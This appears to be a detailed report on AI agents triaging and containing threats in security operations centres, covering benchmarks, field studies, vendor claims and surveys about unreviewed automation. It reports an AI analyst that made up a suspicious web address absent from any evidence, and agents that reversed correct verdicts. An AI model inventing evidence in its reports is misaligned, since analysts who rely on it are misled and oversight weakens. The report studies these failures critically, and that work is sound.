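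Before the agent, rules closed some of these alerts without anyone reading them, so the agent adds an investigation that nobody was doing. Defender has a built-in rule that automatically closes reported-email alerts, and customers have to turn it off before the agent can examine them. Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026) reports that in 2026 Microsoft also activated built-in rules for low-severity alerts at organizations that had not opted out.

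Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on emails and save the correction as a lesson for similar cases. They are more likely to notice a harmless email that the agent escalated than a malicious one that it closed, because only escalated emails remain for them to review. Over time, the lessons could lead the agent to close more emails.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and 10 of them come from real attacks. Its agent has a recall of 95% and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts. On an average day, the results are:

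| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 54 of the alerts the agent escalates is real, so its precision is below 2%. At ten minutes per alert, the agent would still cut analysts' checking time from 1,667 hours for all 10,000 alerts to 85 hours for the 509 it escalates. For half of the escalated alerts to be real, the agent would have to wrongly escalate fewer than one in 1,000 harmless alerts.

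The agent also closes an alert about a real attack every two days on average, so it would miss about 180 attacks a year if each triggered only one alert. Many attacks trigger several alerts, which gives the agent more chances to catch them. But these alerts can look alike, and an agent that closes one may close the others for the same reason.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The agent in the example classifies 95% of alerts correctly, while a program that closed every alert without reading it would be correct 99.9% of the time.

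### Five agent designs on ALERT-BENCH

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured both missed attacks and false alarms with a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a live SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time and had to find its own evidence. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

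The researchers compared five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then built a sixth, AIDA, to correct the failures they saw. The table converts their published rates into counts.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
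| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separate agents investigate, challenge and judge | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

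Of the five common designs, the simplest missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Like the cloud agents that took missing data as a sign of health, these agents often took an empty result to mean the alert was harmless.

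Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the agent had found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. Four of the five designs gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing an alert can end the investigation permanently.

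In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Another sees the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the decision or asks for more evidence, and its instructions require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it.

AIDA's success depends less on the debate between its agents than its design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Adding the challenge and judgment steps reduced false alarms from five to one, but the full system processed more than five times as much text. Much of the gain in recall may come from the investigating agent's instructions, which warn that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless and that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself. Tsegai and colleagues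 adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

ALERT-BENCH also tests a narrow skill, since its main scores mostly measure whether an agent recognizes someone scanning a website. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. AIDA missed four of the remaining five attack alerts, which came from other stages of an attack. Escalating every alert from the two web-error rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. An engineer might not have known in advance that this would work, and on another network a broken link could cause the same errors.

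A second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, provides somewhat broader evidence. Only 20 of its 337 sampled alerts came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts.

If AIDA's error rates from the main test held in the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, it would escalate about 127 alerts a day and close a real one every three days. At the reported 11 cents per alert, it would cost about $1,090 a day. Direct-Prompt would escalate only about 16 alerts a day but close four of the ten real ones. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, but a team would need to measure their recall as well as the number of alerts they escalate.

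### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied how analysts use the Companion, an AI agent that can't close tickets. Two doctoral students worked in a university SOC for 14 months, where they built the Companion and used it on their own tickets. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues. The Companion ran on the SOC's own hardware, and all its tools were read-only. The researchers analyzed 108 tickets on which six analysts had chosen to use it.

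Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their final reports, but its verdict matched theirs on only 67% of tickets:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Most disagreements arose because the Companion was more cautious than the analysts. On 34 tickets, the analysts deleted its recommended action but usually kept much of its evidence.

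The top row matters most for automatic closure because it covers the alerts an agent would have closed on its own. Analysts agreed with all 38 verdicts, but they had read the Companion's report before deciding, and nobody independently checked the tickets. A mistake made by both the Companion and the analyst would therefore not appear in the data. A sample of 38 is also small. Even if one in 20 harmless verdicts were wrong, it would have a 14% chance of containing no errors.

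The Companion made some clear errors. In one report it treated a malware sample as present on a computer because the alert's reference material mentioned it. In another it made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts were reluctant to rely on the Companion until they could check its evidence quickly. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the Companion had consulted, which the language model could not invent. By the last four weeks, analysts were using it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, including a new report layout and instructions that analysts wrote for themselves.

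Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with it, compared with estimates of 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20–30 minutes for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so they understate the saving. But the times for manual work are the analysts' guesses, and analysts may have picked tickets that suited the Companion.

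### Practitioners' doubts and vendors' claims

Many SOC practitioners would not let a language model make the final decision. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analyzing incidents.

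One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. Many participants blamed such errors on SOCs failing to give the model the right information, rather than on the model itself.

They worried most about relying too heavily on a model and missing an attack. The same manager expected staff to skip one review because the model had been working well, then skip more, until it was making decisions that nobody had formally assigned to it. A majority wanted models to err toward false alarms, which would give analysts more alerts to review. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts, an agent that wrongly escalated 10% of harmless alerts instead of 5% would send analysts another 500 a day.

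While others were waiting for better models, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, in which an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The researchers collected opinions rather than error rates, and they recruited ten of the participants through their own industry contacts. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, so some of the complaints are about models that are now old.

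Vendors mostly advertise speed. Google Cloud claims that customers respond to incidents 50% faster. *Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025) says agents work on 75% of the phishing and malware incidents that reach analysts at Microsoft's Defender Experts, and that people and agents together resolve incidents nearly 72% faster. Microsoft also says its triage agent saves St. Luke's University Health Network nearly 200 hours a month by handling thousands of false phishing alarms. Savings of this size are plausible given the university's results, but they don't measure how many real attacks the agents closed as false alarms, since an agent that closed every alert immediately would save even more time.

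According to a Microsoft blog post, *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), the company's phishing agent identifies 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as human analysts working alone. The post doesn't specify how many emails the agent and the analysts each examined, or how many harmless ones the agent flagged. If analysts had time to read only a sixth of the reported emails, an equally accurate agent could find about six times as many malicious ones just by reading them all.

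### How to count missed attacks

An organization can count how often an agent disagrees with human analysts before letting it close any alerts. Liu and colleagues describe running new agents in "dark mode", in which they investigate the same incidents as human analysts while Microsoft monitors the results. Every alert then gets a human verdict to compare with the agent's.

Once the agent is closing alerts itself, the team can take a random sample of them and have experienced analysts investigate again. The analysts shouldn't see the agent's verdict or report, since either could lead them to repeat its mistake. Two formulas turn the result into an estimate:

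missed attacks = alerts closed × (attacks found in the sample ÷ alerts in the sample)

recall = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + missed attacks)

Because real attacks are so rare, the sample has to be very large. In a 30-day month, the agent in the earlier example catches 285 real alerts and closes about 285,000 alerts, 15 of them real. A team that re-checks a random sample of 3,000 closed alerts will probably find no attacks. When a random sample of n closed alerts contains no attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of attacks among closed alerts is below about 3/n. For 3,000 alerts, that limit is one in 1,000, so the agent could have missed as many as 285 attacks. Checking the sample at ten minutes per alert would take 500 hours, and the team would learn only that the agent's recall was probably between 50% and 100%.

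The team can use those hours better by checking more of the alerts where mistakes are likely. Across the five common designs on ALERT-BENCH, 18% of the alerts that agents closed after finding no records came from the attack, compared with 9% of the other closed alerts. A SOC could sample heavily from alerts closed after empty searches and from those involving important machines, while still checking some from every other group. It should estimate the number of missed attacks separately for each group and add the results. Otherwise, the extra checks on risky alerts would make the agent look worse than it is.

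Staged attacks measure recall more directly. If a team triggers 100 alerts with harmless imitations of real attacks and the agent escalates 95, its recall on similar attacks is probably between 89% and 98%. But a team can only stage attacks it has thought of.

The organization also has to keep checking the agent, because attacks and ordinary activity change. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested an agent on four kinds of real alert from a large company. Software rewrote the agent's instructions until the agent caught every threat in 100 past alerts of each kind. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent still caught every threat in three of the four. In the fourth, suspicious programs running on computers, average recall fell to 80.7%, or about 12 missed threats out of 60. The test treated the company analysts' past decisions as correct, so it would not count a miss if those analysts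 had also dismissed the threat.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose re-checking samples of closed alerts after deployment and rewriting the agent's instructions as soon as a check finds a missed threat. A monthly check would probably come too late to stop an intruder who needs two days to steal a company's files, though it may help the agent catch the next one.

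## Automatic containment of attacks in progress

Microsoft's Defender security products can disable a user account or cut a computer off from the network during an attack without prior approval. This feature, which Microsoft calls automatic attack disruption, is the clearest case of AI acting on its own on corporate networks, because Microsoft builds it in, recommends leaving it on and reports using it at large scale.

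### From scattered signals to a locked account

According to Microsoft (2025), the feature dates from 2023. It joins signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls, and then contains them.

The accountant's stolen account shows why the first stage matters. A click on a suspicious link, a login at three in the morning and a burst of downloads could each be innocent, but all three together rarely are. Suppose an attacker controls one account in 10,000 on a given night, and that the three signals are 100, 20 and 30 times as common on stolen accounts as on others. If the signals are independent, the odds of an attack are:

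(1 ÷ 10,000) × 100 × 20 × 30 = 6 to 1, or about 86%

A fourth signal that is 50 times as common on stolen accounts, such as a new rule forwarding her email to an outside address, would raise the odds to 300 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. Real signals aren't fully independent. For example, a traveling accountant may both sign in at odd hours and download files for the trip. A learned model can allow for such connections.

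Microsoft combines graph models, which represent links between things such as accounts and devices; boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions; neural networks; and small language models. It trains and tunes them on threat intelligence, past incidents at customers, and activity data from its products.

In the second stage, the software can miss an account the attacker also controls, or treat everyone who received the phishing email as compromised and lock out people who ignored it.

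In the third stage, the software chooses from a short list of actions:

| Action | What it does | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the organization's directory | The person can't sign in to services that rely on the directory |
| Contain user | Temporarily restricts the account's logins, file access and connections on protected devices, but leaves it active in the directory | The person loses access to shared files |
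| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device | Colleagues lose access to anything the device provides |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks the network address of a device that Defender doesn't manage | A legitimate but forgotten server loses its connections |
| Isolate device (preview) | Blocks most of a computer's traffic for a limited time, except to security services | The user can't work online |

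Containment actions on a device rely on the endpoint software's privileged access to that machine. Organizations differ in which actions they let software take without human approval.

Microsoft's 2026 blog post *The agentic SOC* describes this layer as deterministic and policy-bound, although the system contains neural networks. Most likely, learned models estimate whether an attack is happening and what it has reached, and preset responses follow. That puts the feature at L4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, and it doesn't need an AI agent to choose each query.

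Microsoft has since extended automatic containment with predictive shielding, which starts after the first containment. It predicts where the attacker might go next and tightens settings there, for example by disabling a computer's safe-boot mode. These changes can affect machines that the attacker has never touched, so they depend on predicting the attacker's next move as well as identifying the current attack.

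### How Microsoft tests detectors and staff undo actions

Microsoft first runs a new detector in audit mode to check the detector's results before relying on them. It sorts the hits into true and false positives using machine-learning outputs, evidence from its other products and experts' classification of the incidents. Microsoft gradually releases detectors that meet the standard to customers. Its experts continue to review the system's decisions after release, and staff are on call around the clock for abnormal behavior.

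Customers can't inspect Microsoft Defender's models the way Google's engineers could read AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. Prinos and Brush (2026), researchers at the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, describe leading commercial endpoint products as black-box autonomous systems that make vendor-specific decisions. A customer can stage an attack and see how Defender responds, but Microsoft keeps updating the models, so the same attack might get a different response a month later.

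To undo an action, an analyst opens the incident, clicks the contained device or account, and chooses to release or re-enable it. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* says staff can also do this from the Action center, a list of automatic and manual responses. Isolation ends automatically after a limited time. Microsoft doesn't mention a time limit for disabled accounts, so an employee whose account is wrongly disabled probably has to wait until someone notices.

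Analysts may not notice that a security tool has contained an attack automatically. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a malicious website. Within minutes, Defender correctly contained the threat by disabling the account, forcing a password reset and restricting logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

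### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft's most detailed public example comes from QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An attacker used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code onto an employee's computer. Microsoft gives this timeline:

| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines raise alerts in the same second | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The system chooses device isolation | 102 |
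| 09:25:16 | Isolation begins | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

The system isolated the computer instead of disabling the account because the malicious code was already running on the computer and could keep working without the employee's login. No further malicious activity appeared.

Most of the 128 seconds went to the judgment. If an analyst had taken five minutes to approve the isolation, the total would have been 428 seconds. The attacker might have used those minutes to steal passwords or done nothing, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

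The 128 seconds are also counted from the first alert, which may have come after the attack started. In Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its list of attack techniques puts the file's effects at about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker could have had access for most of an hour before the first alert.

### 300 mistakes a month or three

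Microsoft defines its confidence in a containment as the detector's precision and says in its documentation that it keeps this at 99% or higher, based on production data. In *The agentic SOC*, Microsoft instead gives a "99.99% confidence rating" and reports disrupting attacks like ransomware in three minutes on average and containing tens of thousands of attacks a month.

The two rates imply very different numbers of mistakes. Assuming 30,000 containments a month:

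- At 99% precision, 30,000 × 0.01 = 300 are wrong.
- At 99.99% precision, 30,000 × 0.0001 = 3 are wrong.

Both figures could be true if 99% is the minimum for each detector and 99.99% is the average across all of them. Microsoft doesn't explain in the blog post how it calculated the higher figure. A customer deciding what to automate should plan for 99%, which Microsoft repeats as the threshold for device isolation.

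Even that number depends on Microsoft finding out about its mistakes. A customer might release a wrongly isolated laptop and never report it, leaving Microsoft's experts to spot the error from the data. Microsoft also counts attacks rather than the accounts and devices affected. If an attack involves three of these on average, one wrong verdict can lock out three people, and 30,000 attacks mean 90,000 unreviewed changes.

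Attack disruption can reach 99% precision by acting only on the clearest cases, whereas the triage agent in the earlier SOC example had a precision below 2%. Suppose that SOC, with 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them real, let the feature act on the five most obvious attack alerts each day. To keep 99% precision, it could make one wrong containment about every 20 days, or roughly one per 200,000 harmless alerts. People would have to find the other five real alerts. Microsoft's precision figures don't show how many attacks the feature lets through.

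Other companies also sell automatic containment. Darktrace was already promoting what it called autonomous response in *Stop the clock* (Heinemeyer, 2019). Blackpoint Cyber made an AI agent for SOCs generally available in July 2026. According to *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026), the agent contains high-confidence threats to accounts in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Either company's product might lock the accountant's stolen account, but locking an account wouldn't have been enough at QNET, because the attacker's code was running on the computer itself. A buyer comparing Blackpoint with Microsoft would also need Blackpoint's precision, measured the same way as Microsoft's, since "high-confidence" could mean 99% or 90%.

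### When to act before asking

Whether software should act at once or wait for an analyst depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the extra loss from waiting if it is, and C the cost of containing something harmless. Acting at once is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the lowest chance of an attack that justifies acting:

p > C ÷ (L + C)

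Suppose wrongly isolating an accountant's laptop costs $400 in lost work, and waiting 20 minutes for an analyst adds $20,000 to the damage from a real attack. If the chance of an attack is 50%, the expected cost is $10,000 for waiting and $200 for isolating the laptop immediately. Isolating it immediately has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2% (400 ÷ 20,400).

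Suppose that isolating a company's payment server by mistake stops payments for an hour and costs $400,000. If the attack is real, waiting costs $100,000 more than isolating it at once, after subtracting the payments the server takes in the meantime. The break-even point is 400,000 ÷ 500,000, or 80%.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
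| Cost of a wrong containment (C) | $400 | $400,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | 2% | 80% |
| Best choice at p = 70% | Act | Wait |
| Best choice at p = 99% | Act | Act |

An overall precision of 99% is not enough to justify letting a detector isolate the payment server, because p has to be the detector's precision on that kind of machine. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 containments and gets ten wrong, for an overall precision of 99%. If 20 of the containments were payment servers and five of those were mistakes, its precision on payment servers was only 75%, and the company should wait for an analyst before isolating one.

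The rule treats each action separately, so for the laptop it seems to justify acting on very weak evidence. At $400 a mistake, isolating a laptop for each of the triage agent's 509 daily escalations would nearly break even by this rule. But 500 employees losing their computers every day would cost far more than 500 times the cost of one, and the company would soon turn the feature off. A vendor that serves many companies has another reason to set a high threshold, since a faulty update could cause the same mistake at all of them at once.

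The answer also depends on whether an analyst is available. If one can check the payment server within two minutes, the extra loss from waiting might fall from $100,000 to $10,000, which raises the break-even point from 80% to about 98%. The same company could therefore reasonably require approval while analysts are on duty during the day and allow automatic isolation overnight.

A less disruptive action can make the choice easier. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) introduced enhanced containment for critical assets, and Microsoft's documentation describes blocking selected traffic to stop an attack spreading without stopping work. If such a block leaves payments running, a mistake might cost $20,000 while acting at once still saves $80,000 in a real attack, so the break-even probability of a real attack falls to 20%. Microsoft's automatic isolation, which is more disruptive,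 currently covers only workstations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests judging the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most of these criteria concern C. A wrong action does more harm if it affects many machines or an important one, and less if staff can reverse it quickly. Predictability matters because nobody can estimate C for an action whose effects they can't foresee.

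### The argument from attack speed

The main argument for automatic containment is that attackers now move faster than people can respond, so waiting for approval lets the attack continue. CrowdStrike (February 2026) reported that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, a measure called breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike (August 2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

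AI agents are making attacks at this speed cheaper. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI-driven hacking tools. The agency said these tools work faster and search more exhaustively than human attackers, and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a way in within 90 minutes.

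On this evidence, automatic containment helps mainly against attacks that finish after the automatic system can act but before the organization's own staff can. If Microsoft's system takes its average of three minutes and a SOC takes 20, both counted from when the attacker gets in, neither would stop a 27-second breakout, both would stop a 29-minute one, and only the automatic system would stop a five-minute theft. The gap between the two response times is narrow for a bank with analysts on duty all night and very wide for a small company whose only analyst is asleep. Late alerts would reduce the benefit for both organizations.

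In the Argentine attack, by contrast, the agent spent its 90 minutes breaking in, and closing the hole beforehand would have stopped it more reliably than any response afterwards. The NCSC said in November that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen in the whole wave of attacks. The attackers were using known weaknesses, and their tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, although the agency warned that future tools might be quieter.

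This weakens the claim that organizations need AI defenses because attackers have AI. A fully patched server may never need containing. But many organizations have failed for years to follow the same advice, and automatic containment is most useful to those that still don't follow it. The advice is also getting harder to follow. On 1 December the NCSC described a significant step up in AI's hacking ability, after two models solved the hardest test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

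David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, and a successful one is easy to recognize. A defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, and success is harder to measure. Chismon concluded that organizations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them. Microsoft's feature avoids part of this problem because its actions come from a short list and staff can reverse them, but a mistaken lockout is still the kind of self-inflicted damage that concerned him.

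### Provoked lockouts and Microsoft's reply

In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) found that attackers can provoke automatic containment into locking an organization out of its own systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the research to CSO Online, but recommended keeping attack disruption on because even a few extra minutes can let an attacker do serious damage. It said customers who want more control can adjust automation for groups of devices, exclude particular users, devices or network addresses, and reverse any action.

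Those controls also have drawbacks. Microsoft's documentation advises against exclusions because they weaken protection, and reversing a lockout requires someone who can still sign in. The precision figures don't measure the risk of a provoked lockout, because there really is an attacker on the network and the containment could count as correct even though it had the effect the attacker wanted.

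## Which security actions organizations let automation take without review

Most organizations let security software block a malicious file without review, but very few describe their security operations as broadly autonomous. Between those extremes, what they allow depends on how much damage a mistake could do, and often on a default setting that nobody in the organization chose. Surveys are hard to compare because some measure what people trust AI to do, while others measure what they permit or what they use it for.

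### Seven classes of action

*High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) recommends judging automated actions by their benefit and their "regret", meaning the disruption they might cause. *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) calls an action low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even when the intelligence behind it is wrong. Such an action has a cost C close to zero in the decision rule for containment, so it can be worth taking on weak evidence.

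Frick applies this to lists of web addresses and files that other organizations have linked to attacks. Software removes the false positives and sends anything the business is known to rely on to an analyst. It then checks whether anyone in the organization has ever used each remaining item. If nobody has, blocking it is unlikely to interrupt work. In pilot projects, up to 99% of the valid items passed this test.

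Evidence about riskier actions comes mainly from three surveys published in 2026. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 security and IT professionals surveyed by the SANS Institute, a training organization. Kai, which sells software that fixes security weaknesses, published a survey of 500 chief information security officers (CISOs). *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

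| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who a mistake affects | Usual default | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Nothing to undo | Normally nobody | Automatic | Kai's survey: 55% allow automated asset discovery |
| Ranking or closing alerts | Yes, but an attack may continue in the meantime | Nobody at first, possibly everyone later | Defender closes alerts if it found no threat or has dealt with it | Kai's survey: 49% allow automated ranking of vulnerabilities |
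| Blocking a file or message | Usually | One recipient, or everyone who uses a wrongly blocked program | Automatic in Defender | Routine in antivirus software for decades |
| Containing one device or ordinary account | Yes, once someone notices | Usually one person | Automatic in Defender at high confidence | Microsoft reports containing tens of thousands of attacks a month |
| Acting on administrators or production servers | Yes, if someone can still sign in | Dozens of people, or the whole organization | Defender takes some actions automatically unless the customer excludes the asset | Microsoft describes cases, but the three surveys give no figure |
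| Changing policy or installing patches | Sometimes | Everyone who uses the system | Varies by product | Kai's survey: 32% allow automated remediation |
| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Everyone who needs the data | AWS's and Azure's operations agents refuse to delete resources | The three surveys give no figure |

An action that is easy to reverse can still be risky. A wrongly closed alert, for example, is easy to reopen, but the mistake is hard to notice. The Johns Hopkins laboratory classifies patches as high-regret actions because they can stop a system from working, even though they are meant to make it safer. It recommends human oversight of patching, with the amount depending on how much risk the organization accepts.

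### Permission by default

Microsoft has made full automation the default for cleaning up malicious files and programs. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, this applies to organizations that started using its endpoint product on or after 16 August 2020 and have not divided their devices into groups. In 2021 Microsoft extended the default to existing customers who had signed up for previews. It said organizations that required approval had stayed at high risk while actions were pending, and that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. Customers who chose full automation may also have faced more malware, which could explain some of the difference.

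Customers can choose a stricter setting from Defender's three "semi" levels, which fall between full automation and none. The strictest is labeled as requiring approval for all remediation actions, but Microsoft says that automatic attack disruption can still act without approval at the semi level. A security manager who selects this setting might therefore wrongly expect to approve every isolation. To exempt a group of devices, the manager has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft recommends only for a limited number of devices.

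Appel explains in *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR* that attack disruption is also on by default. To turn it off for the whole organization, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. Defender also closes alerts automatically unless the customer turns this off.

The Johns Hopkins laboratory noticed in 2018 that many organizations reviewed their own automated responses but let vendors take the same actions with no insight into how the vendors decided. This could distort the surveys, because a manager might truthfully say that people approve everything the SOC's new AI agent does but forget that Defender has been isolating laptops automatically for years.

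### The SANS 2026 AI Survey

SANS found that 78% of respondents were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. All 536 respondents worked for organizations that were using AI or planning to, so the survey doesn't show how common AI is across all companies. Fourteen companies, including Google and Microsoft, sponsored the survey (SANS, 2026). Bromiley works for Prophet Security.

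Among respondents using AI, 7% (about 5% of all respondents) called their deployment "fully autonomous", defined as operating with very little oversight. Another 27% of AI users described mature production, 33% early production and 21% a pilot, while 11% called their AI mission-critical. The 7% may be too low, because a team whose AI was both mission-critical and autonomous had to pick one description.

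SANS also asked where respondents were confident in AI's security decisions "without human interaction". They could choose several areas:

| Area | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting behavioral anomalies | 29% |

More respondents trusted AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that a threat was real. At least 7% must have chosen response but not confirmation, even though responding to a false alarm can lock an innocent employee out. They may have imagined a person confirming the attack before the AI responded, which would be sensible but would still require human review.

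The survey found that 39% used AI for automated incident response. This could mean anything from opening a ticket to disabling an account, and the answer doesn't show whether anyone approved the action first. The same share used AI to detect anomalies, but only 29% trusted its unreviewed decisions there. If both percentages cover the same people, at least a quarter of those using AI for anomaly detection didn't trust it to decide alone. They may have reviewed its decisions.

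About two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months, and 22% said more than ten times. These figures don't account for how much each team used AI. For example, 20 mistakes could be a good result for a team that used it on 100,000 alerts. The share reporting significant shortcomings in detection or response rose from 45% to 63% in a year, which may be due more to wider use of AI than to worse tools.

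Some of the 32% who said AI had never misled them may not have been able to tell. Only 25% of respondents tracked recall, while 37% tracked precision, 17% the false-positive rate and 45% savings in time and cost. More usefully, 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which lets them compare the results.

### Kai's 32%

Wakefield Research surveyed 500 CISOs for Kai between 15 and 29 June 2026. They worked at private-sector companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million in four markets, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds*. The survey mainly concerned vulnerability management, the work of finding weaknesses and fixing them before an attacker gets in, often by installing a patch or changing a setting.

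THE Journal's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that 32% of organizations allow automated remediation "without human approval". SecurityInfoWatch gives the same figure for automated remediation but does not specify that it happens without approval. It adds that more than 60% said automated actions and checks on repairs still required human intervention. The figures are consistent if roughly a third of companies let software make at least some fixes alone.

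The 32% is high for actions that can break working systems, but it includes both companies that let software update browsers on laptops and companies that let it patch the payment server, and the former are probably more common. The survey's other answers suggest most fixes still depend on people. Only 6% of respondents called their approach primarily machine-led, and 60% of organizations took more than a week to fix a critical vulnerability.

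The 55% figure for asset discovery is surprisingly low. Listing the computers on a network doesn't change them, so it is hard to believe that 45% of large companies forbid software to do it. Many probably just haven't set it up. Kai's figures for what companies "allow" may therefore partly measure what they have installed.

Kai has an interest in these results because its product fixes some weaknesses automatically. For the rest, it prepares the change and leaves it for staff.

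### Confidence, permission and use

Two surveys from 2026 found seemingly opposite attitudes toward AI oversight. Cyware (2026) polled more than 100 security professionals at the RSA Conference, an industry event, and found that 77% preferred AI tools that operate with oversight. Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 and found that the same share, 77%, had at least some comfort with letting AI act without human review.

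The Cyware and Ivanti survey results could both be right, since an analyst may want to approve anything that touches a server but be happy for AI to quarantine an email. Each result also suits the company's products. Cyware promotes AI that keeps analysts in control, while Ivanti sells tools that automate IT and security work. A survey that asked the same people about specific actions would be more useful than either.

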